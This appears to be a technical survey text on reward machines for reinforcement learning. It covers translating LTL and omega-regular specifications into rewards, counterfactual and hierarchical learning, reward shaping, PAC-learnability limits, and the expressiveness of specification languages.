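A designer can draw a small reward machine by hand or generate one from a formula. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, propose reward machines as a common target for many languages, including LTLf and regular expressions, so that one learning algorithm can serve them all. The designer supplies a list of formulas φ₁, …, φₙ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and the compiler proceeds as follows:

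1. It translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula.
2. It runs all the automata in parallel, so that a state of the reward machine is a tuple with one state from each automaton.
3. On each transition, it pays the sum of the rewards rₖ whose automata have just entered, or remained in, an accepting state.

Three automata with four states each give a reward machine with at most 64 states. The translation in the first step can produce far larger automata, with the same doubly exponential worst case as in reactive synthesis. The conversion to a deterministic automaton can by itself add many states. For the formula "the tenth label from the end contains c", the trace could end at any point, so the automaton must track which of the last ten labels contained c, and that takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Camacho and colleagues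 report that existing translation tools nevertheless work well in practice.

The third step has a side effect. Once the agent has delivered the coffee, every longer trace still satisfies ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), so the compiled machine would pay again at every later step. To prevent this, Camacho and colleagues use a longer formula:

G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G(c → X G(o ↔ *last*))

The final part of the formula requires that, after the coffee pickup, the agent is at the office at the last step and at no other. If the agent continues after delivery, the formula becomes false because the office visit is no longer the last step.

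In the slides *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan instead end the episode at delivery. Their machines give a positive reward on entering an accepting terminal state and a negative one, such as −∞, on entering a failing one. They state that any optimal policy for such a machine satisfies the LTLf formula if this is possible. That works when some policy is certain to succeed. In the six-cell office with random slips, every first move has a 10% chance of landing on the decoration, so every policy has an expected reward of −∞. The policy that succeeds 81% of the time therefore has the same expected reward as one that walks into the decoration.

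A reward of 0 for failure avoids this tie, but discounting can then make the agent prefer a faster route that is less likely to succeed. Suppose a safe route always delivers the coffee in ten steps and a shortcut delivers it in four steps with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the safe route and 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) assumes a deterministic environment so that the optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability.

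### Three ways to learn

The simplest method is Q-learning on the product MDP. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in state (s, u) and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over a′ and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. This method uses the machine only as memory and makes one update per step.

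Counterfactual experience also uses the machine's structure. After each real step, the algorithm computes what the machine would have done from each of its states and learns from all of these transitions. Suppose an agent without coffee steps into the office, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates at 0. The real transition earns no reward, so the estimate for "no coffee" stays at 0. From "has coffee", the same step would have led to "delivered" with a reward of 1, so that estimate rises to 0.5. The next time the agent steps into the cell from which it entered the office, the "has coffee" estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23. The agent can therefore learn the way to the office before it has ever picked up coffee.

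These extra samples are valid because the machine's state does not affect how the agent moves. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) justifies using them with other automata in the same way. With a table of estimates, the method converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. The original 2018 algorithm, QRM, applies the same idea but keeps a separate estimate function for each machine state. The two are identical with tables but differ with neural networks, where QRM needs one network per machine state.

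Replaying an experience as if the reward machine were in a different state can teach the agent something false if completing a subtask changes the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas et al., 2025) uses a delivery task in which a box disappears from its cell once the agent collects it. If the agent later crosses the empty cell, a replay from the state "nothing collected" teaches it that there is no box there, which is false at the start of an episode. The algorithm must then replay only from machine states that are still reachable.

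Hierarchical learning splits the task into options, which are policies each trained to cause one transition of the machine. In a task to deliver coffee and mail, for example, one option fetches the coffee first and another fetches the mail first. A higher-level policy chooses among the options. Every environment step trains all the options, so progress is fast at first.

However, each option optimises only its own transition. Suppose one coffee cell is three steps from the agent and nine from the office, and another is five steps from the agent and three from the office. The coffee option learns to go to the first cell, which is nearer to the agent, so the whole trip takes twelve steps instead of eight. Hierarchical learning can therefore converge to a suboptimal policy even with unlimited training.

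### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested QRM in 2018 on four office tasks, ten construction tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, and ten tasks in "water world", where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared it with Q-learning on the product and with two hierarchical methods, one of which used the reward machine to discard useless options. In the office, QRM solved all four tasks optimally within 50,000 training steps, while Q-learning did not and the hierarchical methods converged to worse policies. QRM also did best in the other two environments.

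The journal version tested counterfactual experience in similar environments and on HalfCheetah. In the lap-running task, the agent trained with counterfactual experience completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, and the hierarchical agent completed about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while the other agent learned to brake in time. DDPG, a standard continuous-control algorithm used as the baseline, did no better than random after 30 million steps.

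The hierarchical method did better on a second HalfCheetah task, in which the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last. Hierarchical learning reached the last point in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience needed 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, because replaying a step from a later machine state earns a reward only if that step reaches the last point.

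The extra updates also take computing time. On a single office task, Q-learning took 2.5 seconds, counterfactual experience 11.9 and hierarchical learning 16.1. On all ten Minecraft tasks, the times were 1.3, 49 and 62 minutes, because every real step produced an update for each machine state of each task. Comparing only training steps therefore favours the newer methods, although they can run many of these updates in parallel.

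### Shaping the reward automatically

Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these additions mostly cancel. The step into state s₁ contributes γΦ(s₁), and the next step, discounted by γ, contributes −γΦ(s₁). If the run never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's policy does not affect the initial state s₀, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the run ends after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, and this term does depend on the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires every terminal state to have zero potential.

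For a simple reward machine, a program can compute a potential from the machine alone. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small deterministic MDP in which the agent can choose any label it likes, and compute the value v of each state by value iteration. With γ = 0.9, "has coffee" is worth 1, because one label is enough to earn the reward, and "no coffee" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The potential is Φ = −v, so it is −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for both terminal states. Each transition then pays as follows:

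| Machine state | Label | Next state | Original reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | {} or o | No coffee | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No coffee | c | Has coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee | d | Failed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Has coffee | {} or c | Has coffee | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Has coffee | o | Delivered | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Has coffee | d | Failed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shaping keeps the returns in the right order, even though breaking a decoration gives a reward of 0.9 and fetching coffee gives none. An agent that wanders forever without coffee receives 0.09 at every step, so its discounted return is also 0.9. An agent that fetches coffee on its first step and delivers it on its fourth receives 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, for a discounted return of about 1.63. Without shaping, the returns for breaking a decoration, wandering and delivering coffee were 0, 0 and 0.73, so shaping raises each by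 0.9.

Another potential, from earlier work by Camacho and colleagues, sets Φ to minus the smallest number of transitions to an accepting state. The agent then gets a reward of 1.1 for picking up coffee and only 0.2 for each step of wandering beforehand. However, it gets 2 for breaking a decoration, because "failed" is terminal and must have potential 0. If failure does not end the episode, the designer can give "failed" a potential of −3, which makes the reward for entering it −0.7.

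Reward shaping has helped mostly in small environments. Camacho and colleagues found that it significantly improved learning in both gridworlds but not in water world, the only one of their three environments where they used neural networks. In the journal experiments, shaping improved Q-learning and counterfactual experience in the gridworlds, but it made every method worse when the methods learned all the water-world tasks together.

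Part of the gain from shaping in tabular learning may come from the initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The journal experiments started every estimate at 2, so for the coffee task shaping has the same effect as starting at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it. The true values are at most 0.9 and 1, respectively, so shaping leaves the agent much less overestimation to correct.

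### Practical costs

A reward machine needs a state for every stage of the task that the agent must distinguish, and tasks with subgoals in any order have many stages. If the agent must collect coffee, mail and a newspaper in any order and then go to the office, the machine needs a state for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of items the agent may have, plus "delivered" and "failed" states, for a total of ten. The agent can collect the three items in 3! = 6 orders. With ten items, there are 1,024 combinations and more than 3.6 million orders. Counterfactual experience adds to the computation because it performs an update for each machine state at every step.

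Levina and colleagues ran into this limit in their delivery tasks. An automatic translation produced separate states for different orders of the same boxes, and the machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory. Their method, QCoRM, learns one policy per subtask, so a task with eight boxes and a station needs only nine policies. A higher-level policy chooses the order of subtasks using a table of the estimated number of steps remaining from each machine state. This table can still grow exponentially, but each entry is a single number. QCoRM also reduces the reward for a subtask when the whole episode takes longer than necessary, to avoid the short-sightedness of hierarchical learning.

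With eight boxes, QCoRM found an optimal policy and learned faster than counterfactual experience, while hierarchical learning failed. It was the only method that learned to reach four positions in any order with HalfCheetah. With three positions, it initially learned more slowly than counterfactual experience. These results make QCoRM the stronger choice when subtasks can be completed in any order, but they provide little evidence about tasks with a fixed sequence.

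*About Time* (2025) extends reward machines with clocks to handle time limits, so the agent can replay an experience with different clock readings as well as different machine states. Trying every reading would take too much computation, so the method replays only readings close to the real ones, typically within five time units.

Somebody also has to write the machine and its labelling function, although some methods infer machines from experience and others generate them with a language model. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write the machine, the labelling code and a short description of each state. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current state's description instead of an arbitrary state number, so what it learns about picking up a red key can help with a blue one. In a three-dimensional Minecraft-like world, much larger than the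 earlier office grid, an agent trained this way learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. Because the baseline lacked intermediate rewards, the comparison mainly shows the value of dividing the task into stages.

Without such intermediate rewards, an agent that explores at random may never see a reward, and counterfactual experience helps only when some step would have completed the task from another machine state. Olivieri and colleagues combine counterfactual experience with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as if the agent's goal had been the place where it ended up. They copy each run once for every automaton state and then add a relabeled version of each copy, so a four-state automaton yields eight artificial runs from one real run.

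## Turning infinite-horizon formulas into rewards, and what can be learned

The reward machine for coffee delivery gives its reward once, at the end. A task such as "keep delivering coffee" has no end at which to give it, and an agent that maximises discounted return may not maximise the probability of meeting such a specification. The shortcut in the coffee task showed that this can happen even in a task that ends, and which route the agent prefers depends on γ. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal after 20 steps, while a risky route reaches it after 8 steps but fails one time in five. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the step after it arrives. The probability of satisfying F goal is 1 on the safe route and 0.8 on the risky one. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 for the safe route and 0.8 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.344 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky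 route. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.818 and 0.738, so it takes the safe route.

The preference switches where γ²⁰ = 0.8γ⁸, which gives γ = 0.8^(1/12) ≈ 0.982. In general, if the risky route succeeds with probability q and saves d steps, γ must exceed q^(1/d) for the agent to prefer the safe route. Both q and d depend on the environment's dynamics, which the designer does not know in advance. If the risky route failed once in a thousand attempts, the threshold would be about 0.99992. A designer could choose γ very close to 1 to be safe, but Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that learning algorithms then converge slowly and can become unstable.

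Sometimes no discount factor is high enough. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire dangles across the path between A and B. The robot can avoid it by walking from A through D and C to B and returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens the short loop permanently.

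Suppose the four sides of the loop are equally long and the repair takes no time. A safe round then covers six sides, and a short round covers four. In the long run, the risky strategy earns an average of 0.8/4 = 0.2 rewards per side, and the safe strategy earns 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The risky strategy also has the higher discounted return for every γ, but it keeps the patrol going forever with probability only 0.8, while the safe strategy does so with probability 1. The rankings differ because the reward depends on the number of rounds, whereas the specification depends only on whether the rounds ever stop.

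### Automata for infinite traces

Most methods derive the reward from an automaton for the formula. An omega-regular objective is any condition on infinite traces that a finite automaton can check, and every LTL formula expresses one. Most of the translations below use Büchi automata. Many authors mark accepting transitions instead of accepting states, and the automaton then accepts a trace if it takes a marked transition infinitely often. For the patrol, a four-state automaton can wait for A, B, C and D in turn, with a mark on the transition that completes the round.

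A Büchi automaton for F G o, "go to the office and stay there", needs a nondeterministic choice of when the agent has arrived for good. In a product MDP, the agent can make this choice itself as an extra action. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton suits this. It has a first part without accepting transitions, a deterministic second part that contains all of them, and jumps from the first to the second.

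For F G o, the first part is a single state, "waiting", which ignores all labels. At any step the agent may jump to "committed". There, the label o triggers an accepting transition back to the same state, and any other label leads to a dead state. The agent should jump once it has settled in a spot it cannot slip out of. If every spot in the office carries some risk of slipping out, no policy can satisfy the formula anyway.

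Not every nondeterministic automaton can be combined with an MDP in this way. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next label is o, and an automaton for the formula X o ∨ X ¬o must choose which disjunct to check before the toss. Every trace satisfies the formula, but the agent guesses correctly only half the time, so its highest probability of acceptance in the product is 0.5 instead of 1. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if this gap does not occur in any MDP. According to Kazemi and colleagues, every omega-regular objective has such an automaton, and suitable limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a popular choice.

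### Translations to discounted reward

Sadigh and colleagues started this line of work in 2014 by translating an LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and deriving a reward from its acceptance condition. They hoped that the policy with the highest discounted return would also have the highest satisfaction probability. In 2019 Hahn and colleagues published a counterexample, on which the patrol robot example is based. Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that gives a fixed reward whenever a limit-deterministic automaton reaches an accepting state. Alur, Bansal and colleagues note in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this scheme can also select the wrong policy for any discount factor below 1.

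The 2019 work also fixes this by adding a "success" state, which the agent's task is now to reach. Each time the product MDP takes an accepting transition, the run moves to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, and a run with only m of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵐ, so the length of each round no longer matters. In the patrol, the safe strategy reaches the success state with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8, so the agent avoids the wire for every ζ.

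The scheme can still overvalue a run that fails late. Suppose a robot can start its patrol through a door that jams half the time but otherwise lets it patrol forever, or through a corridor where every round carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent breakdown. The satisfaction probability is 0.5 for the door and 0 for the corridor, where a breakdown is certain to happen eventually. With ζ = 0.99, however, the robot in the corridor reaches the success state before breaking down with probability 0.91, so the agent chooses the corridor. With ζ = 0.9999 this probability falls to 0.09 and the agent chooses the door. The switch happens at about ζ = 0.999, and would happen closer to 1 if breakdowns were rarer.

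The guarantee therefore depends on ζ. For every MDP and formula there is a threshold below 1, and if ζ is above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the success state also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The designer cannot compute this threshold because it depends on the transition probabilities. However, Hahn and colleagues state that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 is correct. A learner that uses discounting to solve the resulting reachability problem also needs a large enough discount factor.

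Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) avoid the extra state by using two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discount the future by γ₁. All other states give no reward and discount the future by γ₂, which lies between γ₁ and 1. If an agent visits an accepting state every 20 steps forever, its return from such a state is (1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁γ₂¹⁹). This should be close to 1. With γ₁ = 0.99, it is 0.84 for γ₂ = 0.9999 and 0.98 for γ₂ = 0.99999, so γ₂ has to be much closer to 1 than γ₁. The guarantee again holds only above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

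Alur and colleagues show that a standard learner with one discount factor can handle this scheme. Where the smaller factor, γ₁, applies, the simulator ends the run with probability 1 − γ₁/γ₂. The learner uses the larger factor, γ₂, throughout, with the rewards rescaled to match.

Eventual discounting discounts only at steps with a positive reward. If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 − γ, a run with m accepting transitions has a total discounted reward of 1 − γᵐ, however many steps lie between them. This equals the probability of reaching the success state when ζ = γ. Eventual discounting therefore removes the bias towards short routes but keeps the corridor problem, and its discount factor also has to exceed a threshold.

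Alur and colleagues prove that every translation to discounted reward on the original environment has this weakness. In their example, action a₁ reaches the goal at once with probability p₁ and otherwise leads to a dead end, while action a₂ leads to a waiting room. If p₁ = 1 and the waiting room has no exit, a₁ is the right choice, so a correct reward must give it a higher return by some margin. If p₁ is slightly below 1 and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that opens once in a million steps on average, a₂ is the right choice, because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty and a₁ does not. But with γ = 0.99, rewards a million steps away have almost no weight, so the returns barely change and the agent still chooses a₁.

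A sufficiently rare exit has the same effect for any other discount factor. The argument applies even to rewards that depend on the whole history, if the designer fixes the reward and γ before knowing the transition probabilities. A similar argument applies to safety formulas.

### Translations to average reward

The limit-average reward is the limit of the average reward per step as the run gets longer, so late rewards count as much as early ones. For F goal, a two-state reward machine is enough. It gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. For G ¬d, the machine gives 1 per step until the agent breaks a decoration.

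Recurring tasks such as G F c (get coffee infinitely often) are harder, because rewarding each coffee favours speed, as in the patrol. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only labels works for "infinitely often" tasks, and left open whether one that also reads states and actions could.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a machine for every omega-regular objective. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends committed to a behaviour that satisfies the formula, regardless of how often an accepting state is visited. In the patrol, both loops would earn 1 per step, so the safe strategy would average 1 and the risky one 0.8.

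Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer can then find the accepting end components of the product MDP, the regions in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula. For each state in such a region, the reward machine designates one action, chosen so that an agent that follows these actions satisfies the formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows them and nothing after it deviates. If every step in the region were rewarded, the agent might stay there without doing its task. In an example by Le and colleagues, action a moves the agent back and forth between states s₀ and s₁, action b keeps it at s₀, and the task is to visit s₁ infinitely often. Both states belong to the region, so an agent that chose b forever would receive the full reward. The machine prevents this by designating a in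 both states.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition the agent takes and recomputes the regions from this record. A region may have an exit that the agent has not yet seen. An agent that stays in such a region will almost surely take the exit at some point, and the machine then updates the regions and lets the agent earn rewards again.

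The machine can be very large because it needs a state for every possible record of transitions. In the six-cell office, the agent can reach 18 product states and has four actions with at most two outcomes each, so there are up to 144 transitions and as many as 2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 10⁴³ records. When the possible transitions are known, the machine is no larger than the automaton.

Le and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns policies for such machines. In round k it runs a standard discounted learner with discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and permitted failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities sum to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is below two. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm returns is optimal for the average reward. This settled a question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether an algorithm can learn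 LTL objectives in the limit without knowing the transition probabilities. However, the agent cannot tell when it has reached that round, and the result gives no bound on how long it takes.

These methods all let training restart from the initial state. Kazemi and colleagues study agents that learn during a single uninterrupted run, such as a robot in a plant that nobody resets. They restrict the formulas to absolute liveness properties, which stay true of a run when any finite sequence of events is added before it. F o, G F c and F G o qualify, but G ¬d and the coffee formula do not. An engineer can turn any satisfiable formula φ into an absolute liveness property by writing F φ, but converting G ¬d to F G ¬d lets the robot break any finite number of decorations.

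They also assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is then either 0 or 1. A reward of 1 for each accepting transition is safe in this setting, because no mistake is permanent and the agent cannot trade reliability for speed. The assumption excludes the patrol robot that can disable itself.

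The product with the automaton can still contain traps. For example, an automaton for F G a ∨ F G ¬a may commit to one half of the formula and be unable to switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state, with a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that depends only on the current product state and maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. The required penalty depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often, which again depends on the unknown environment.

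The researchers tested the methods on ten problems without restarts, training 200 random parameter settings per method and problem for ten million steps each. On many problems, neither Hahn and colleagues' 2019 method nor Bozkurt and colleagues' method succeeded with any setting. The new method had at least one successful setting on every problem, although a user would still have to find it. When the researchers tuned all methods by hand and allowed the older ones to restart, learning times were broadly similar. The new method took about 1 second on one problem where the others took 10 and 20 seconds, and 16 seconds on another where they took about 3.

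### Combining a formula with a reward

Some tasks include both a requirement and a preference. A robot that must bring mail and coffee to an office may fetch them in either order, but the coffee stays hotter if it fetches the mail first. For such tasks, Hahn and colleagues propose the omega-regular reward machine, a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. The agent should choose a policy with the highest discounted reward among those that maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. They suggest this for the boat race too, so that the reward for hitting targets is used only to choose among policies that finish the race.

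An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the agent can choose a, which gives a reward of 1, or b, which gives no reward, and must choose b infinitely often. Postponing the first b always raises the discounted return, but an agent that postpones it forever violates the requirement. The return can get arbitrarily close to 1/(1 − γ) but cannot reach it, so the agent can only aim for a nearly optimal policy.

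The learning method splits each run into two phases. In the first, the agent collects the ordinary rewards and moves to the second phase with probability 1 − γ at each step, which has the same effect as discounting. In the second, it receives no reward until an accepting transition takes it to the success state, which gives a large reward f. This reward must be large enough that no gain in ordinary reward can make up for a lower satisfaction probability. If the best policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the next best with probability 0.8, f must exceed roughly five times the largest possible difference in discounted reward, or roughly a thousand times if the next best achieves 0.999.

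Hahn and colleagues tested this on nine small problems with tabular Q-learning and checked each learned policy against exact values computed from the known model. The largest product had 1,254 states. The patrol robot learned to avoid the wire after 350,000 episodes, which took under three minutes. The office tasks needed optimistic initial estimates to encourage exploration, and the team set f and ζ separately for several problems.

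### Environments that samples cannot tell apart

Every guarantee so far either depends on an unknown threshold or holds only in the limit. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a stronger guarantee by bounding the number of samples in advance. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted reward.

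Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. This excludes formulas such as F o, G ¬d and G F c.

The proof uses two environments, each with a start state g, a good state h and a bad state q. In the first, action a₁ moves the agent from g to h with probability p, and a₂ moves it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at g, and it can never leave h or q. The second environment is the same except that the two actions swap roles. In either environment, the agent can satisfy the formula F h with probability 1 by repeating the action that leads to h.

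Until the agent leaves g for the first time, both environments produce exactly the same observations. After N attempts, the probability that the agent has never left g is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case the algorithm has no information about which environment it is in. Any single policy has satisfaction probabilities in the two environments that add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 it cannot be nearly optimal in both. In at least one of them, the algorithm therefore fails at least half the time when it has seen no exit. To keep the total failure probability below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

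N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this means 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no number of samples computed from their size is enough for every p.

The same problem can arise with any formula that is not finitary. Such a formula has a trace that ends in a repeating cycle, and a later event can change whether the trace satisfies the formula, no matter how many times the cycle has repeated. For G ¬d, the cycle is a string of empty labels and the event is a broken decoration. Yang and colleagues label the start region with the cycle, one exit with a continuation of the cycle, and the other exit with the event. An algorithm that could learn this formula could then also solve the problem with F h.

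The proof that finitary formulas can be learned is constructive. If a formula is always decided within H steps, the product MDP becomes an ordinary task with a horizon of H steps and a reward of 1 on success, which a known algorithm solves with polynomially many samples. The bound on the number of samples grows with H and the size of the automaton.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms on two environments. In the environment with states g, h and q, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples each combination needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell.

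Alur and colleagues concurrently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications and that the argument carries over to reachability. Their proof uses two actions that both look perfectly safe over a limited number of samples, although one has a tiny chance of failure at every step. Their theorem establishes that some safety specification is not PAC-learnable, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each non-finitary formula individually.

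They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A specification is robust if a small error in the estimated transition probabilities leads to only a small loss. In one example, a first action keeps the agent in a safe state and a second takes it to an unsafe one, so the first always satisfies the formula and the second never does. If each action instead has a small probability δ of doing the opposite, an agent that repeats the first action eventually becomes unsafe, and the second action, which now succeeds with probability δ, becomes the best choice. An agent that learned from this slightly wrong model would fail with certainty in the true environment. Discounted return is robust, so no translation that takes a bounded number of environment steps at a time can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for a discounted reward is nearly optimal for the formula.

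The PAC guarantee for discounted reward is also weaker than it may seem. If the agent in the two environments above receives a reward of 1 on reaching h, with γ = 0.99 and p equal to one in a million, the optimal policy has a discounted return of only about 0.0001. An algorithm with a permitted error of 0.01 can therefore return any policy, including one that always chooses the wrong action, and still meet its guarantee. Discounted tasks are learnable because the objective gives almost no weight to the distant events that make the original task hard.

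### Ways around the theorem

PAC guarantees are possible if the designer knows a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, as in work by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that Yang and colleagues cite. The agent can then rule out a transition after enough attempts without seeing it. If the bound is 0.01, 688 attempts without seeing a particular transition rule it out with 99.9% confidence. A 12-by-12 office with four actions has 576 combinations of state and action. To be 99.9% sure that it has missed no transition in any of them, the agent needs about 1,320 attempts at each, or roughly 760,000 in total. It then knows which end components exist, but it still has to estimate the probabilities of reaching them.

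Other algorithms need a bound on time instead. Le and colleagues list methods that rely on a known mixing time, which measures how soon a policy's average reward settles near its long-run value, or on a known recurrence time. Such a bound excludes environments where the decisive event takes a million steps. The simpler construction by Le and colleagues requires knowing which transitions are possible.

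A designer can also change the objective by adding a deadline. This makes the formula finitary, so "reach the office within 200 steps" is PAC-learnable. Such requirements become very long in plain LTL, where "p holds for 100 steps" needs 100 terms, so several languages offer shorter notation for bounded tasks.

Geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), by Littman and colleagues, gives each temporal operator a random deadline by making it expire with some probability at every step. For example, F₀.₁ goal requires the agent to reach the goal before the operator expires, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. Each operator tests only whether an event happens before the deadline, so it does not add up repeated visits to a bad state as a discounted penalty on states would.

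However, the random deadline again favors faster routes. For the two routes from the start of this section, the probability of satisfying F₀.₁ goal is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 on the safe route and 0.8 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.34 on the risky one. These probabilities equal the discounted returns for γ = 0.9. The designer has to choose the expiry probability to suit the length of the task, which again requires some knowledge of the environment. In 2021, Yang and colleagues listed whether GLTL is learnable in general as a question for future research.

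Finally, an algorithm can report how good its result is instead of guaranteeing a certain quality in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) for reachability objectives that runs for a set time and returns a policy and a bound on its error. In an unfavourable environment the bound can be 1, which gives no information about the policy's quality, but the user at least learns that more training is necessary.

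The impossibility results concern guarantees that must hold in every environment, including those where a transition too rare to observe decides the outcome, so they do not show that learning fails in a typical one. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the algorithms found nearly optimal policies for every value of p tested, given enough samples. Alur and colleagues show that average reward has no PAC algorithm either, so the limitation is not specific to logic. They add that existing methods for LTL work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. An engineer who has measured how often a robot's wheels slip, or who can specify a deadline for the delivery, often has the information that the theorems assume is missing.

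## What each language can and cannot express

A language's expressiveness determines which tasks a designer can state, not whether an agent can learn them. Researchers compare specification languages by the sets of traces they can describe, the policies they can make optimal, and the rankings of policies they can produce. A language that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

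### Sets of traces

LTL cannot express the requirement that p holds at every even position (0, 2, 4, …) and may or may not hold at the odd ones. The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → X X p), is too strict because if p holds at position 1, it must also hold at positions 3, 5, 7 and so on. An automaton can express the requirement with only three states, "even", "odd" and "failed". In "even", a label with p moves it to "odd" and a label without p moves it to "failed". In "odd", any label moves it back to "even".

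Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express the requirement that p hold at every even position of a trace. Consider the traces in which p is false only at position k. Such a trace meets the requirement if k is odd and violates it if k is even. Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that an LTL formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all of these traces with k > n, so every LTL formula gets some of them wrong. Linear dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and Vardi define alongside LTLf, can express such requirements on finite traces because it adds regular expressions.

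Reward machines are finite automata, so they can reward any regular pattern in the history, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognise. They cannot express tasks that need unbounded memory. Suppose a robot collects parcels at a depot, leaves, and must deliver exactly as many as it collected. A reward machine with 50 states cannot give each of the 51 counts from 0 to 50 its own state, so two counts, perhaps 12 and 37, must share one. From then on the machine treats both runs alike, so if it rewards 12 deliveries after 12 pickups, it also rewards 12 deliveries after 37. A finite machine is enough for a robot that holds at most 20 parcels, but the designer has to build a new one for a robot that can hold more.

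Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to reward machines. A transition can raise or lower a counter, and it can depend on whether the counter is zero. The parcel task needs one counter and two states besides the final one:

- In "collecting", each pickup adds 1 to the counter, and departure moves the machine to "delivering".
- In "delivering", each delivery subtracts 1. When the counter reaches 0, the machine pays a reward of 1 and stops.

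The counter takes the values 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 over three pickups, a departure and three deliveries, and the same machine works for three thousand parcels.

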